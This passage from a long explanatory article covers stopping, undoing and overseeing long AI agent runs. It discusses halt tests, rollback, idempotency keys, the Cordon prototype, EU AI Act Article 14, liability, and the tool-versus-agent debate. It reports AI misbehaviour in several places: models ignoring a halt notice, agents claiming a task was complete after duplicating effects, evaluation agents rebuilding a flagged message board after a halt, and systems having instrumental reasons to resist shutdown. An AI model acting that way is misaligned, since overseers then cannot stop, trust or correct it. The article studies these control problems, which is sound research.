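Munirathinam then repeated the halt test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the notice in the command output. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 94%). GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. So not all models fail the test as the two OpenAI models did.

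For comparison, Munirathinam had the harness check every tool result for the halt marker and end the loop when it appeared. This worked in all 120 trials on a simulated task with six models. Munirathinam notes that the design guarantees this result, because a model can't continue after the harness ends the loop. The test mainly shows that the software worked. The software also raised no false alarms in 60 trials without a halt notice.

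Without this mechanism, the same six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini accounted for 20 of those stops, so the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100 trials. One of the five was Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, which stopped in at most 5 of its 20 trials, so the problem is not confined to models from 2024.

The samples are small, though, with 20 trials per model in most conditions, and most of the models are old. The tasks were also harmless. The agents had no advance instruction to obey the marker, and including one might improve the results. Still, the experiments give users a good reason to press the stop button, which can end the loop, instead of typing a request in the chat that the model may treat as just more text.

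### What remains after the run

Scheduled work can still run after a successful stop. Suppose the shop's agent had given the mail service the last 75 emails with an instruction to deliver them at nine the next morning. Pressing stop that evening would end the run, but the emails would still go out at nine unless the owner cancelled them at the mail service. Zhan and colleagues designed Airlock to hold scheduled actions separately from agents because the agent that created an action may finish long before the action is due. The timed tasks and routines that some coding agents create may also need to be cancelled separately.

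A coding agent may start a test server, a file watcher or a long script and leave it running in the background. Ending the agent's process doesn't necessarily end these programs, which are called child processes. A harness that runs everything in a temporary machine can remove them all by deleting the machine. On a developer's own laptop, someone may have to find and stop them manually.

A stopped run may also be resumable. Genkit lets a user resume an aborted task from the last completed round of tool calls, without repeating calls that finished. But an email that was being sent when the user pressed stop probably doesn't count as finished, so resuming the task could send it again.

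Shared files can carry a mistake into runs that haven't started yet. If the agent saved the wrong price in the shop's price list, tomorrow's run might read it and update the website. Correcting the file may not be enough. In one of Zhan and colleagues' test workflows, an agent reads an outdated setting during a long conversation and keeps using it after someone has corrected the source. So the person who stops a run has to check what it wrote and who or what has read it since.

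The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an extreme case involving agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, not agents serving a user's request. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the agents' message board, but its significance wasn't clear at first and the run continued. A later halt didn't last because new agents rebuilt the board.

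## Undoing effects and holding them back

A user who has stopped a run may also want to reverse what it did. The harness can often return the agent to an earlier point, but that restores only the agent's own memory and files. It doesn't retract an email that gave a customer the wrong price.

### Why restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint. Its main limit, which engineers found long before AI agents existed, is that it cannot undo effects outside the system. If a computer prints a page and then rolls back, the page stays printed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) defines a system's "outside world" as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back. For an agent, the outside world includes mail services, banks and anyone who has read its messages.

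The output commit problem is that before a system sends a message to the outside world, it has to make sure that it will never roll back the state from which it sent the message. It may have to save a record first, which can delay the message. The classic problem concerns crashes, and the record keeps information about what the system sent from being lost. Agents add a second difficulty because the message itself may be a mistake, which even a perfect record can't undo.

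Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which effects they have already released, so resuming from a checkpoint can repeat one. For example, if the program crashes just after paying a supplier and the harness restores a checkpoint from just before the payment, the agent has no record of it and pays again.

*ACRFence* (2026), a security paper, reproduced this kind of error in Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs that resumed from a checkpoint repeated the action, while none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. The experiment placed the checkpoint at the worst possible moment, so it shows that repetition can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

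### Making it safe to try again

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $20 is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. To make other operations safe to repeat, a program can attach an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at one action. The service carries out the action for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result.

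*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the request:

k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

A hash function turns text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. A key made by hashing the request therefore stays the same if the harness repeats the request exactly. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes each request afresh, so the second attempt may be worded slightly differently and get a different key. A retry in the next time period would also get a new key. It seems safer for the harness to save the key before the first attempt and reuse it.

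*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an effect after a network fault, using 25,930 runs of nine recent models on simulated services. When the service had done the work and only its response was lost, the strongest models checked before trying again and duplicated the effect in 0.5% of runs. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, because they checked before it arrived, found nothing and sent it again.

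Li proves that more careful checking can't solve this. Suppose a payment request times out. Either it got lost, or it will take effect after a delay δ. The service's records may lag by λ, and until they show the payment, the agent can't tell the two cases apart. An agent that always completes a lost payment within time T must resend it by then. It will also resend a delayed payment, so it pays twice whenever δ > T + λ.

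Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If every payment takes effect within two minutes or not at all, and the records are at most two minutes behind, an agent that waits four minutes can rely on what it sees. Few services document such a limit. People who check after a run stops have the same problem. An owner with five unconfirmed emails could find none of them in the Sent folder, and all five could still go out a minute later.

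When Li let every operation that changes something accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But only the company that runs a service can add support for keys. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on 12 tasks in which the service's confirmation went missing. Repeating the call duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45%, because only three of the 12 operations recognised them, though those three produced no duplicates.

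The user may not hear about any of this, since in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Compensation

When a system can't roll an effect back, someone may still be able to compensate for it with a new action, such as refunding a charge. "Sagas", a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes how to do this for a long process. Their method divides the process into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating step Cᵢ. If the process fails after step k, the system runs Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁, compensating for the most recent step first.

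For example, an online shop charges a customer's card, reserves the goods and books a courier. If the booking fails, the shop releases the goods and then refunds the customer. Other people can see the stages in between, and until the refund arrives the customer has less money and might miss a rent payment. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, writes that to fully roll back an agent, the harness would need a checkpoint, a record of every outside effect since that checkpoint, and a compensating action for each effect. The rule permitting an action would also have to state its compensating action, and an agent would need explicit permission for any irreversible action.

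Tallam also treats permission for an action as permission for the compensating action that undoes it. That makes sense for booking and cancelling a reservation, but it would also let an agent with permission to refund customers charge them again.

Other activity can also make a compensation fail. Suppose an agent mistakenly raises the recorded stock of an item from 10 to 15, and the shop sells 12 before anyone notices. Subtracting the extra five leaves a stock of −2, and two customers have paid for items the shop doesn't have. Tallam lists such interference between agents as an open problem, along with the overhead of saving checkpoints, which grows with the size of the agent's context. Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, has tested the core of the design but has not tested the full design on a live agent benchmark.

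The compensating call can itself time out. Sah and colleagues list this fault, but their experiments don't cover it.

### Four effects of one run

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to correct the sales tax and deal with a customer's complaint about it. The agent edits the code on a separate branch, a parallel version of the project. It also publishes a new version of a tax package that other shops use, refunds the customer $40 and deletes a customer record that it thinks is a duplicate. The owner then discovers that the agent misread the tax rules and that the record was not a duplicate. The table shows what undoing each effect would typically involve.

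| Effect | What undo means | Who can do it | How long it stays possible | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit on a branch | Discarding the branch | Anyone with write access | Until someone merges it | Stray files, results of automated tests |
| Published package | Withdrawing the version and publishing a corrected one | The package's owner, within the registry's rules | The registry may limit withdrawal, but a correction is usually possible later | Copies that others have installed |
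| $40 refund | Cancelling it, or charging the customer again | The shop and its payment provider, and the customer for a new charge | Cancelling works only until the provider processes it | Usually both entries on the customer's statement |
| Deleted record | Restoring it from a backup | The database administrator | Until the backup expires | Gaps since the backup, and orders that failed meanwhile |

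The edit is the easiest effect to undo, but undoing it can still fail. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran scripted sequences in which an agent damages a project's files, then tried to recover with Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code. Git's restore and reset commands each left a median of 73 differences from the original state, partly because they don't remove new files that Git isn't tracking. The work couldn't resume in any of 15 trials. Adding a command that deletes untracked files fixed 12 of the trials, and the other three failed because the agent had changed file permissions. If the agent works on a temporary machine, deleting the machine avoids the problem.

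The owner can correct the public version of the package but not the faulty copies that shops have already installed. Each shop has to update its own copy, and some may have charged the wrong tax by then.

The refund is already a compensation, so reversing it requires a second one. The owner would have to ask a customer who had complained about being overcharged to pay $40 again, and many shops would accept the loss instead.

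Whether a deleted database record can be recovered depends on how the database was set up before the run. Some databases only mark a record as deleted and keep it for a while, which makes recovery much easier. Otherwise, the administrator needs a backup to restore it. With hourly backups, at most an hour of changes to the record is lost.

### Giving the stop button more to work with

According to Tallam, the last point at which a tool call can be blocked without compensation is when it leaves the system. Several designs delay that point.

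An agent that has to email 200 customers can save the emails as drafts for a person to send. If the owner stops the run halfway through, the agent hasn't emailed anyone, and the owner can delete the drafts. Similarly, an agent can submit code changes as a pull request, which a person can review before merging.

In a dry run, a tool reports what a command would do without doing it. Before an agent deletes duplicate customer records, a dry run might list 412 of them, which would alarm an owner who expected about 20. The data may change between the dry run and the real one, so once the owner approves the list, the agent should delete exactly those records instead of searching again.

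Delaying an agent's actions gives the user time to change their mind. If an agent produces an email every three seconds and the system holds each one for ten minutes, up to 200 are waiting at any time. The stop command must also empty this queue, or the emails will still go out. The delay doesn't help if the user is asleep for those ten minutes.

A queue can instead hold every effect until a person or a program has checked it, however long that takes. Cordon uses this design.

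### How Cordon commits or aborts a run

Cordon is a research prototype that sits between the agent and its tools. It groups all the tool calls for one task into a transaction, which is a set of changes that a system accepts or rejects together. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a repair note to a file and prepares a message for the staff's Slack channel. Cordon handles this in three stages:

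1. It prepares the effects without letting them take hold. The repair note goes into a shadow copy of the workspace, where the agent can read it in later steps but nobody else can see it. The Slack message goes into an outbox with its destination, its permissions and an idempotency key. Cordon also records which earlier results each item came from.
2. It checks the whole set against its rules. The record links the message to the summary and the summary to the logs, so Cordon can treat the message as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.
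3. It commits or aborts. To commit, it copies the approved file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. To abort, it discards the shadow copy and cancels everything in the outbox.

If the price emails were waiting in such an outbox, aborting the transaction would cancel all 200. Once their release began, some could again be in flight. Cordon therefore records each item's status, and after a crash it doesn't resend a message unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

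Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks of their own, each of which led to a risky effect, such as leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file or deleting many files. The agent used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the risky effect occurred in all 45. Existing defences that Chen and colleagues adapted for the test stopped it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45.

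The perfect score is limited evidence for Cordon because its developers built the tasks around the kinds of risk it checks for. Every task contained such a risk, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. To test for excessive blocking, the developers ran parts of two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks. The agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% both ways on the other. These results suggest that Cordon doesn't interfere with ordinary work, though harmless tasks that closely resemble the risky ones would be a harder test.

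The tasks were also very short. Without Cordon they took about 26 seconds on average, with fewer than four model calls each, so the results are weak evidence about runs that last for hours. When the test approved every request, the average rose to 31 seconds. That includes about 12 seconds of waiting for approval, far less than a run would wait if the person approving requests were away.

Cordon's guarantees cover only the effects it can observe. If a tool can't describe what it changes, Cordon either refuses the call or records that the effect is outside its control. The rules tested on the 45 tasks would probably let a wrong price through, since it is neither a secret nor a mass deletion, but the owner would still have a chance to notice it in the outbox.

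### What a check has to read

Wang and colleagues also asked which controls could have caught the errors in the 95 failed runs in their study. They counted a control only if it would have both detected the error and reached the part of the system the error had affected. More than one control could count for the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
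| A statement of the goal and limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when the agent is stuck | 40% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Restoring a checkpoint | 1% |

Checkpoints presumably score so low because they can't detect errors. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, if someone had known when to do it. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. A user in that position would do better to correct the request before restarting the run.

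The agents' own attempts at recovery were no better. In 34 runs, they responded to a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the mistaken information, and only four removed part of it.

These figures are judgements, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The study also can't show how many mistakes a queue like Cordon's would catch, because none of the 95 runs changed an outside system. The results do suggest that the check before release should cover the original request and the evidence the agent ignored, as well as the finished email.

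### Effects that can't wait

Some steps can't proceed until an earlier action has taken effect. An agent that orders packaging may need the supplier's confirmation number to book a delivery, and it can't get one while the order is held in an outbox. Cordon's shadow copy lets the agent reread a file it has changed, but it can't provide a confirmation from a supplier that hasn't received the order. The run therefore has to commit the order before booking the delivery, and stopping the run later won't undo the order unless the supplier cooperates.

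A long wait also makes the check less reliable. A colleague may edit the same files, or a customer may cancel a subscription before an email about it goes out. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which a team tests one version of a program but releases the next. The harness can reduce this risk by tying each approval to an exact version and requiring new approval for any later version.

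The queue also postpones review without shortening it, since reviewing 2,000 tool calls at the end of a run takes as long as approving them one by one during it. A queue helps most when it holds only the effects that are hard to undo. If only 16 of the 2,000 calls are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's estimate, the owner could review them in 16 minutes at a minute each.

That estimate doesn't fit a run that sends 200 emails. The owner could instead read the shared text once, check the rule that chose the recipients, and open a few of the emails. This would catch a wrong price in the shared text but might miss a mistake in a single customer's email.

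## Legal duties and responsibility for a run

When an agent sends a wrong email, three questions need separate answers: whose account the action traces back to, who had a duty to supervise, and who could actually have prevented the harm. The person who started the run is the obvious one to blame, but may not be the answer to all three.

Suppose a shop owner starts a run that emails 200 customers, and the owner asks an employee to watch it. The employee spots a wrong price and presses the stop button at once, but the agent is sending the emails from a script that the button doesn't stop, so every customer gets one. The emails can be traced to the owner because they were sent from the owner's account, while the employee had the duty to supervise. Neither could quickly halt the script, but the company that built the harness could have made the stop button end it.

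### What Article 14 requires

The supervision rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already regulate. Or its provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) may intend it for one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education or the administration of justice. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

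According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
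- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 doesn't define "safe state". An agent that halts with five payments unconfirmed doesn't seem to be in one. A provider would have a stronger case that the state was safe if the system also listed those payments.

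The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes close only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where the deployer normally can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Since the legislators wrote that rule for one kind of system, they presumably didn't mean to impose it on others. Oversight of those other systems must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that works alone for hours should need more oversight than a system that waits after each answer.

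Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it can't override. A limit that the harness enforces fits this description much better than an instruction in the prompt. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the amendments of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under product safety laws. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers often replace the models behind their agents, so it may matter a great deal whether a new model counts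 as a significant change.

### A recruitment run with 2,000 calls

Recruitment is a fairly clear case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen and rank job applicants as high-risk. Suppose a manager asks such an agent to process 500 applications. For each one, the agent opens the CV, checks it against the job requirements, records a score and sends an invitation or a rejection. That is four calls per application, or 2,000 in total, and nobody reviews anything before the emails go out.

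Once Article 14 applies, the provider's compliance will depend on whether the product gave the manager a real chance to oversee the run. The number of unreviewed calls won't by itself put the provider in breach. If the product displayed only "in progress" until the end, the manager could hardly monitor the run, and could override a rejection only after the applicant had received it. The provider would be in a much better position if the agent held the rejections until the manager had seen the scores and the reasons for them.

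It is less clear how much the manager would then have to read. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes a form of oversight that examines only a system's overall results. For example, the overseer of a system that decides on pay rises checks that the results as a whole stay within a set level of parity, without looking at individual decisions. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission forum, argues that evidence of oversight has to cover every action of an agent, because calls that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

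The post makes a good case for keeping complete records, but nobody needs to read all of them. Comparing the rejection rates of men and women would reveal a bias that no single CV could show. But the comparison would miss an applicant rejected because the agent misread a date, so the manager should also check some individual rejections, especially borderline ones.

The employer, as the deployer, has lighter duties than the provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if certain risks arise. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to implement the provider's oversight measures. If the instructions were simply to "review rejections before sending them", an employer that ignored them would probably still breach its general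 duty to follow instructions. The lack of a clear obligation matters more for elaborate measures, such as a separate monitoring system.

Employers already face some restrictions before December 2027, though. Nannini and colleagues also list Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which limits decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect people.

### When research and coding fall outside Article 14

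Neither a report on the car battery market nor a repair to a shop's sales tax code falls under any of the areas in Annex III, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to either run, however many calls it made. For both kinds of agent, Nannini and colleagues list the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may also apply if a coding agent's work ends up in such a product.

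Whether an agent comes under Article 14 depends on its purpose, not the length of the run. A ten-hour coding run can fall outside the article, while a two-minute ranking of job applicants falls under it. A deep research product sold for general research can also come under Article 14 if an employer has it investigate and rank applicants, because that is an employment use. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties.

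Some uses are hard to classify under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains employees on the job, which may or may not count as vocational training. They also cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively classified. That study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, so the share may be different now.

Other laws still apply where Article 14 doesn't. For example, a shop that overcharges its customers may owe them a refund, whether an agent or an employee wrote the faulty code.

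### Agents that are too fast to oversee

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve with agents. Overseers have to understand in real time what the system is doing, but agents can act faster than people can follow. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. Rollback doesn't help after an irreversible action.

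The company that sells an agent may also know too little about the model inside it, because the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists loss of control as a risk but doesn't cover emergency stops.

The objection to kill switches is weaker against the stop button in Article 14, because a person can press it for a reason nobody foresaw. Agents' speed is the more serious problem, since the person has to notice in time that something is wrong. But the provider partly controls that speed. The recruitment agent could score 500 applications in an afternoon but wait until the next morning to send the rejections.

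Delays like this make agents less useful. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work independently, and conclude that the Act is poorly suited to them. Nannini and colleagues find the problem in the product instead, concluding that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This seems closer to the text of Article 14, which requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. If nobody can oversee a recruitment agent, the provider has a reason to keep it off the market, and the difficulty of oversight is a poor excuse for selling it.

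### Blame without control

An employer could satisfy its duty on paper by naming an overseer who has no realistic chance of doing the job. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a podcast in which Melanie Fink, who teaches European law, discusses how civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions that involve AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them. Fink describes this as setting the human up for failure.

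The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone". AIhub, a website about AI research, explains that a person in this position absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash. The recruitment manager would be in one if the employer had filled the manager's afternoon with meetings, named them as overseer of all 2,000 calls, and then blamed them for 50 wrongful rejections.

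*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) helps explain why that would be unfair. It argues that people are morally responsible if they have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, and control over their own actions. A manager who can stop a run but sees only the status "in progress" has some of the power and almost none of the knowledge.

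Telling the manager about automation bias wouldn't give them that knowledge or the time to use it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also describes an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing the bias.

Fink advises giving overseers tasks that people do well. People are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of a system's output, but they can listen to those it affects. In the recruitment run, someone with the authority to reconsider rejections could hear applicants who object. This would help only applicants who complained, and only after their rejections had gone out. Fink also warns that having a human in the loop is not a reason to relax other safeguards.

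### The person who chose the goal and the permissions

However, besides overseeing the agent, the recruitment manager chose the task, started the run and perhaps let the agent send emails without approval. Nobody could have known what call 1,400 would do, but the manager knew before the run that the agent might reject people while nobody was watching. If people could escape responsibility by showing that they couldn't follow what the agent was doing, they would have a good reason to watch it less.

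*Better together*, an article on fairness and human oversight in the AI Act, describes the argument that assigning oversight to a person gives others someone to hold accountable, since AI systems have no legal liability of their own.

The case for holding the manager responsible is strong if the manager made those choices, but much weaker if the employer had set the permissions, or accepted the supplier's defaults, and the manager only typed the request. In that case the employer should be held responsible for the permissions and for leaving the manager no time to supervise, and the provider for any stop button that didn't work. The law can also require an employer to compensate the applicants without treating the manager as mainly to blame.

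In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which was passed in 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute the cause of the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or blame somebody else's negligence. The shop owner couldn't defend a claim by arguing that the agent chose the wrong price by itself, but could argue that the stop button failed.

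A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about fares, and the tribunal did not accept that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about an ordinary chat, so it is only modest evidence of how courts will treat long runs.

### The Singapore Consensus on interrupting agents

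The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting of AI safety experts in May, breaks down the work of stopping an agent in more detail. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls.

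The developer is responsible for building shutdown and override controls that work outside the model's reasoning. These should include ways to redirect the agent without ending the whole workflow, and milder measures such as slowing it down. The deployer decides when to intervene, in proportion to how serious the problem is. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the deployer, a cloud platform or both, has to halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects on that environment.

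In the case of the price emails, the developer should have made sure that the stop command reached the script. The owner should have told the employee when to press stop, and whoever ran the machine would have to clean up any files the script left behind. But none of them could take back the emails already sent. The principle defines interruptibility as the ability to reverse actions at any point, even though it also states that actions may be irreversible. A system that sends emails can come close to meeting that definition only if it holds them for a time before sending.

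A separate principle, on human oversight, is more realistic for long runs. Because people can't approve every action in a long chain, it calls for human decisions at set points that depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. In the recruitment run, an obvious point would be just before the rejections go out.

The Consensus is guidance, not law, so no regulator can fine a company merely for ignoring it. It could still matter in a negligence lawsuit, because a court might consult such guidance when deciding which precautions were reasonable.

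## Whether a run of several hours is still tool use

A recruitment agent that shows its scores to a manager and waits is rather like a calculator, because a person decides what to do with the result. If the agent sends the rejections itself, the comparison is harder to defend. People who call AI "just a tool" usually mean to reassure others, for example that the system has no aims of its own or that a person makes the decisions. Only some of those reassurances hold for a run of several hours.

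Writers on AI safety were arguing about tools and agents years before long runs became common in products. They mostly had in mind hypothetical systems far more intelligent than people, so their conclusions may not apply to an agent that repairs a shop's sales tax code. But their careful definitions are still useful.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue a goal and wanted to make sure the goal was compatible with what people want. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a safer design, an AI that works like Google Maps. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays the best one, and he can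 follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

In his account, tools and agents begin with the same calculation. Both find the action that would score highest on some measure P, given a set of data D:

a* = argmaxₐ P(a | D)

A tool then reports the action a* to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent executes it. If programmers can separate calculating a* from executing it, they can choose to have the system report a* instead. Karnofsky expected a very powerful AI used in this way to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". He thought that if a powerful AI could run as a tool, it could probably help people work out how to build a safe agent, and earlier research on that problem might turn out to be unnecessary.

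Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that the word "report" hid much of the difficulty. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check. The designers could require explanations that people understand, but then the system would choose its words for their effect on the reader, and someone would have to make sure it chose them honestly. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, though he left open whether a tool might be the better design.

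He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Karnofsky's definition runs into another difficulty with a long run, because his tool treats its data as fixed. In an agent run, each call returns a result rₜ, which the harness adds to what the model reads next:

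Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ {rₜ}

The model needs the result of each call before it can choose the next. So a developer can't turn a coding run into a tool, in Karnofsky's sense, by having the system report once at the end. The system would have to report before every call and let a person make the call, so a run of 2,000 calls would require 2,000 reports.

Karnofsky anticipated part of this. Critics told him that a tool might need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that it could have a "safe set of simple actions", such as queries to Google, and could ask for anything beyond that. He added that developers could drop steps of human review once experience showed that they were working as intended. This describes deep research quite well, since it mostly involves searching and reading. Coding agents have similarly lost many of their approval steps, but for actions that change things,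 which goes beyond what Karnofsky proposed.

He later gave the distinction less weight. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that he had not seen AI researchers use the argument, which made him doubt its importance. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning and thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in the tool approach but now thought it more likely to be infeasible.

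### Oracles, genies and the pressure to act

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "genie" as a system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one, a category that fits many long runs better than "tool" does. Bostrom uses "tool" for software that doesn't pursue goals at all. His other categories are oracles, which answer questions, and sovereigns, which pursue open-ended aims without waiting for commands. By these definitions, a background coding run is a very modest genie, since it acts on a request and then returns control.

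Bostrom wanted to know which kind of system people could control most easily, and he did not assume that an oracle, a system that answers questions, was safe. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several of Bostrom's worries about oracles. For example, an oracle might steer its users towards easier questions, and people might misuse correct answers.

Gwern thinks people would not be content with tools even if tools were safer, partly because human review is slow. By Amdahl's law, if review takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. In his example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program, so improving the program can at most double the overall speed.

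The same calculation works for the run of 2,000 calls. Suppose the agent needs five seconds for each call and a person needs ten to review it. The run takes 8 hours 20 minutes. With an infinitely fast agent, it would still take 5 hours 33 minutes, while dropping the review would cut it to 2 hours 47 minutes, so a company that wants faster runs gains more by removing the person than by improving the model.

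Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose what to look at next learns more from the same effort than one that works with whatever it receives. Deep research products, for example, look for missing figures instead of answering from one fixed set of pages. An agent can also decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there".

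A system administrator described a small version of this in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Once one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He called this step "a natural progression just in process automation" and added that the results still surprised him after long experience.

Gwern's argument has done well as a forecast of what companies would sell, but it is less convincing as a reason to give up review. He points to chess played by teams of humans and computers, where the humans eventually contributed more mistakes than good moves. But chess has an agreed measure of success. When an agent writes to a shop's customers, success depends largely on what the owner wants, which the owner knows better than the model does.

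*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) partly answers the argument from speed. An AI's quick reactions can justify letting it make tactical decisions, such as individual trades. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, so people have time to evaluate advice about them and much less reason to hand them over. In a coding run, choosing the next file to open is tactical, while a decision to change prices in the live shop can usually wait for the shop's owner.

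### Drexler's bounded services

In his main argument, Drexler emphasizes whether a system's task has limits more than whether the system acts. He describes AI as a collection of services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Agents are one kind of product that can provide such services, so in his terms a system can act and still be much like a tool.

Drexler was responding to the worry that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, because both would help it succeed. He replied that this holds for goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system, by contrast, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so acquiring more computers would only waste effort. Drexler took this distinction between bounded tasks and open-ended goals to show that even extremely capable AI need not have dangerous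 ambitions.

He also recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system told to play the best possible game of chess might try to convert every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort. A request to "improve this codebase" doesn't either, so somebody has to add a limit to the request or set one in the harness.

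A series of bounded tasks can also be unbounded, for example if each pass of an agent's work takes two minutes and schedules another. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later restatement of Drexler's model, emphasises systems made up of several AI systems.

### Five questions about four runs

The question "is it a tool?" mixes several others together. The table separates five of them and applies them to four examples.

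| | Overnight compiler | Deep research run | Background coding task | Agent that schedules its next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | A developer or a timer | A user or a program | A developer or a trigger | A person at first, then the schedule |
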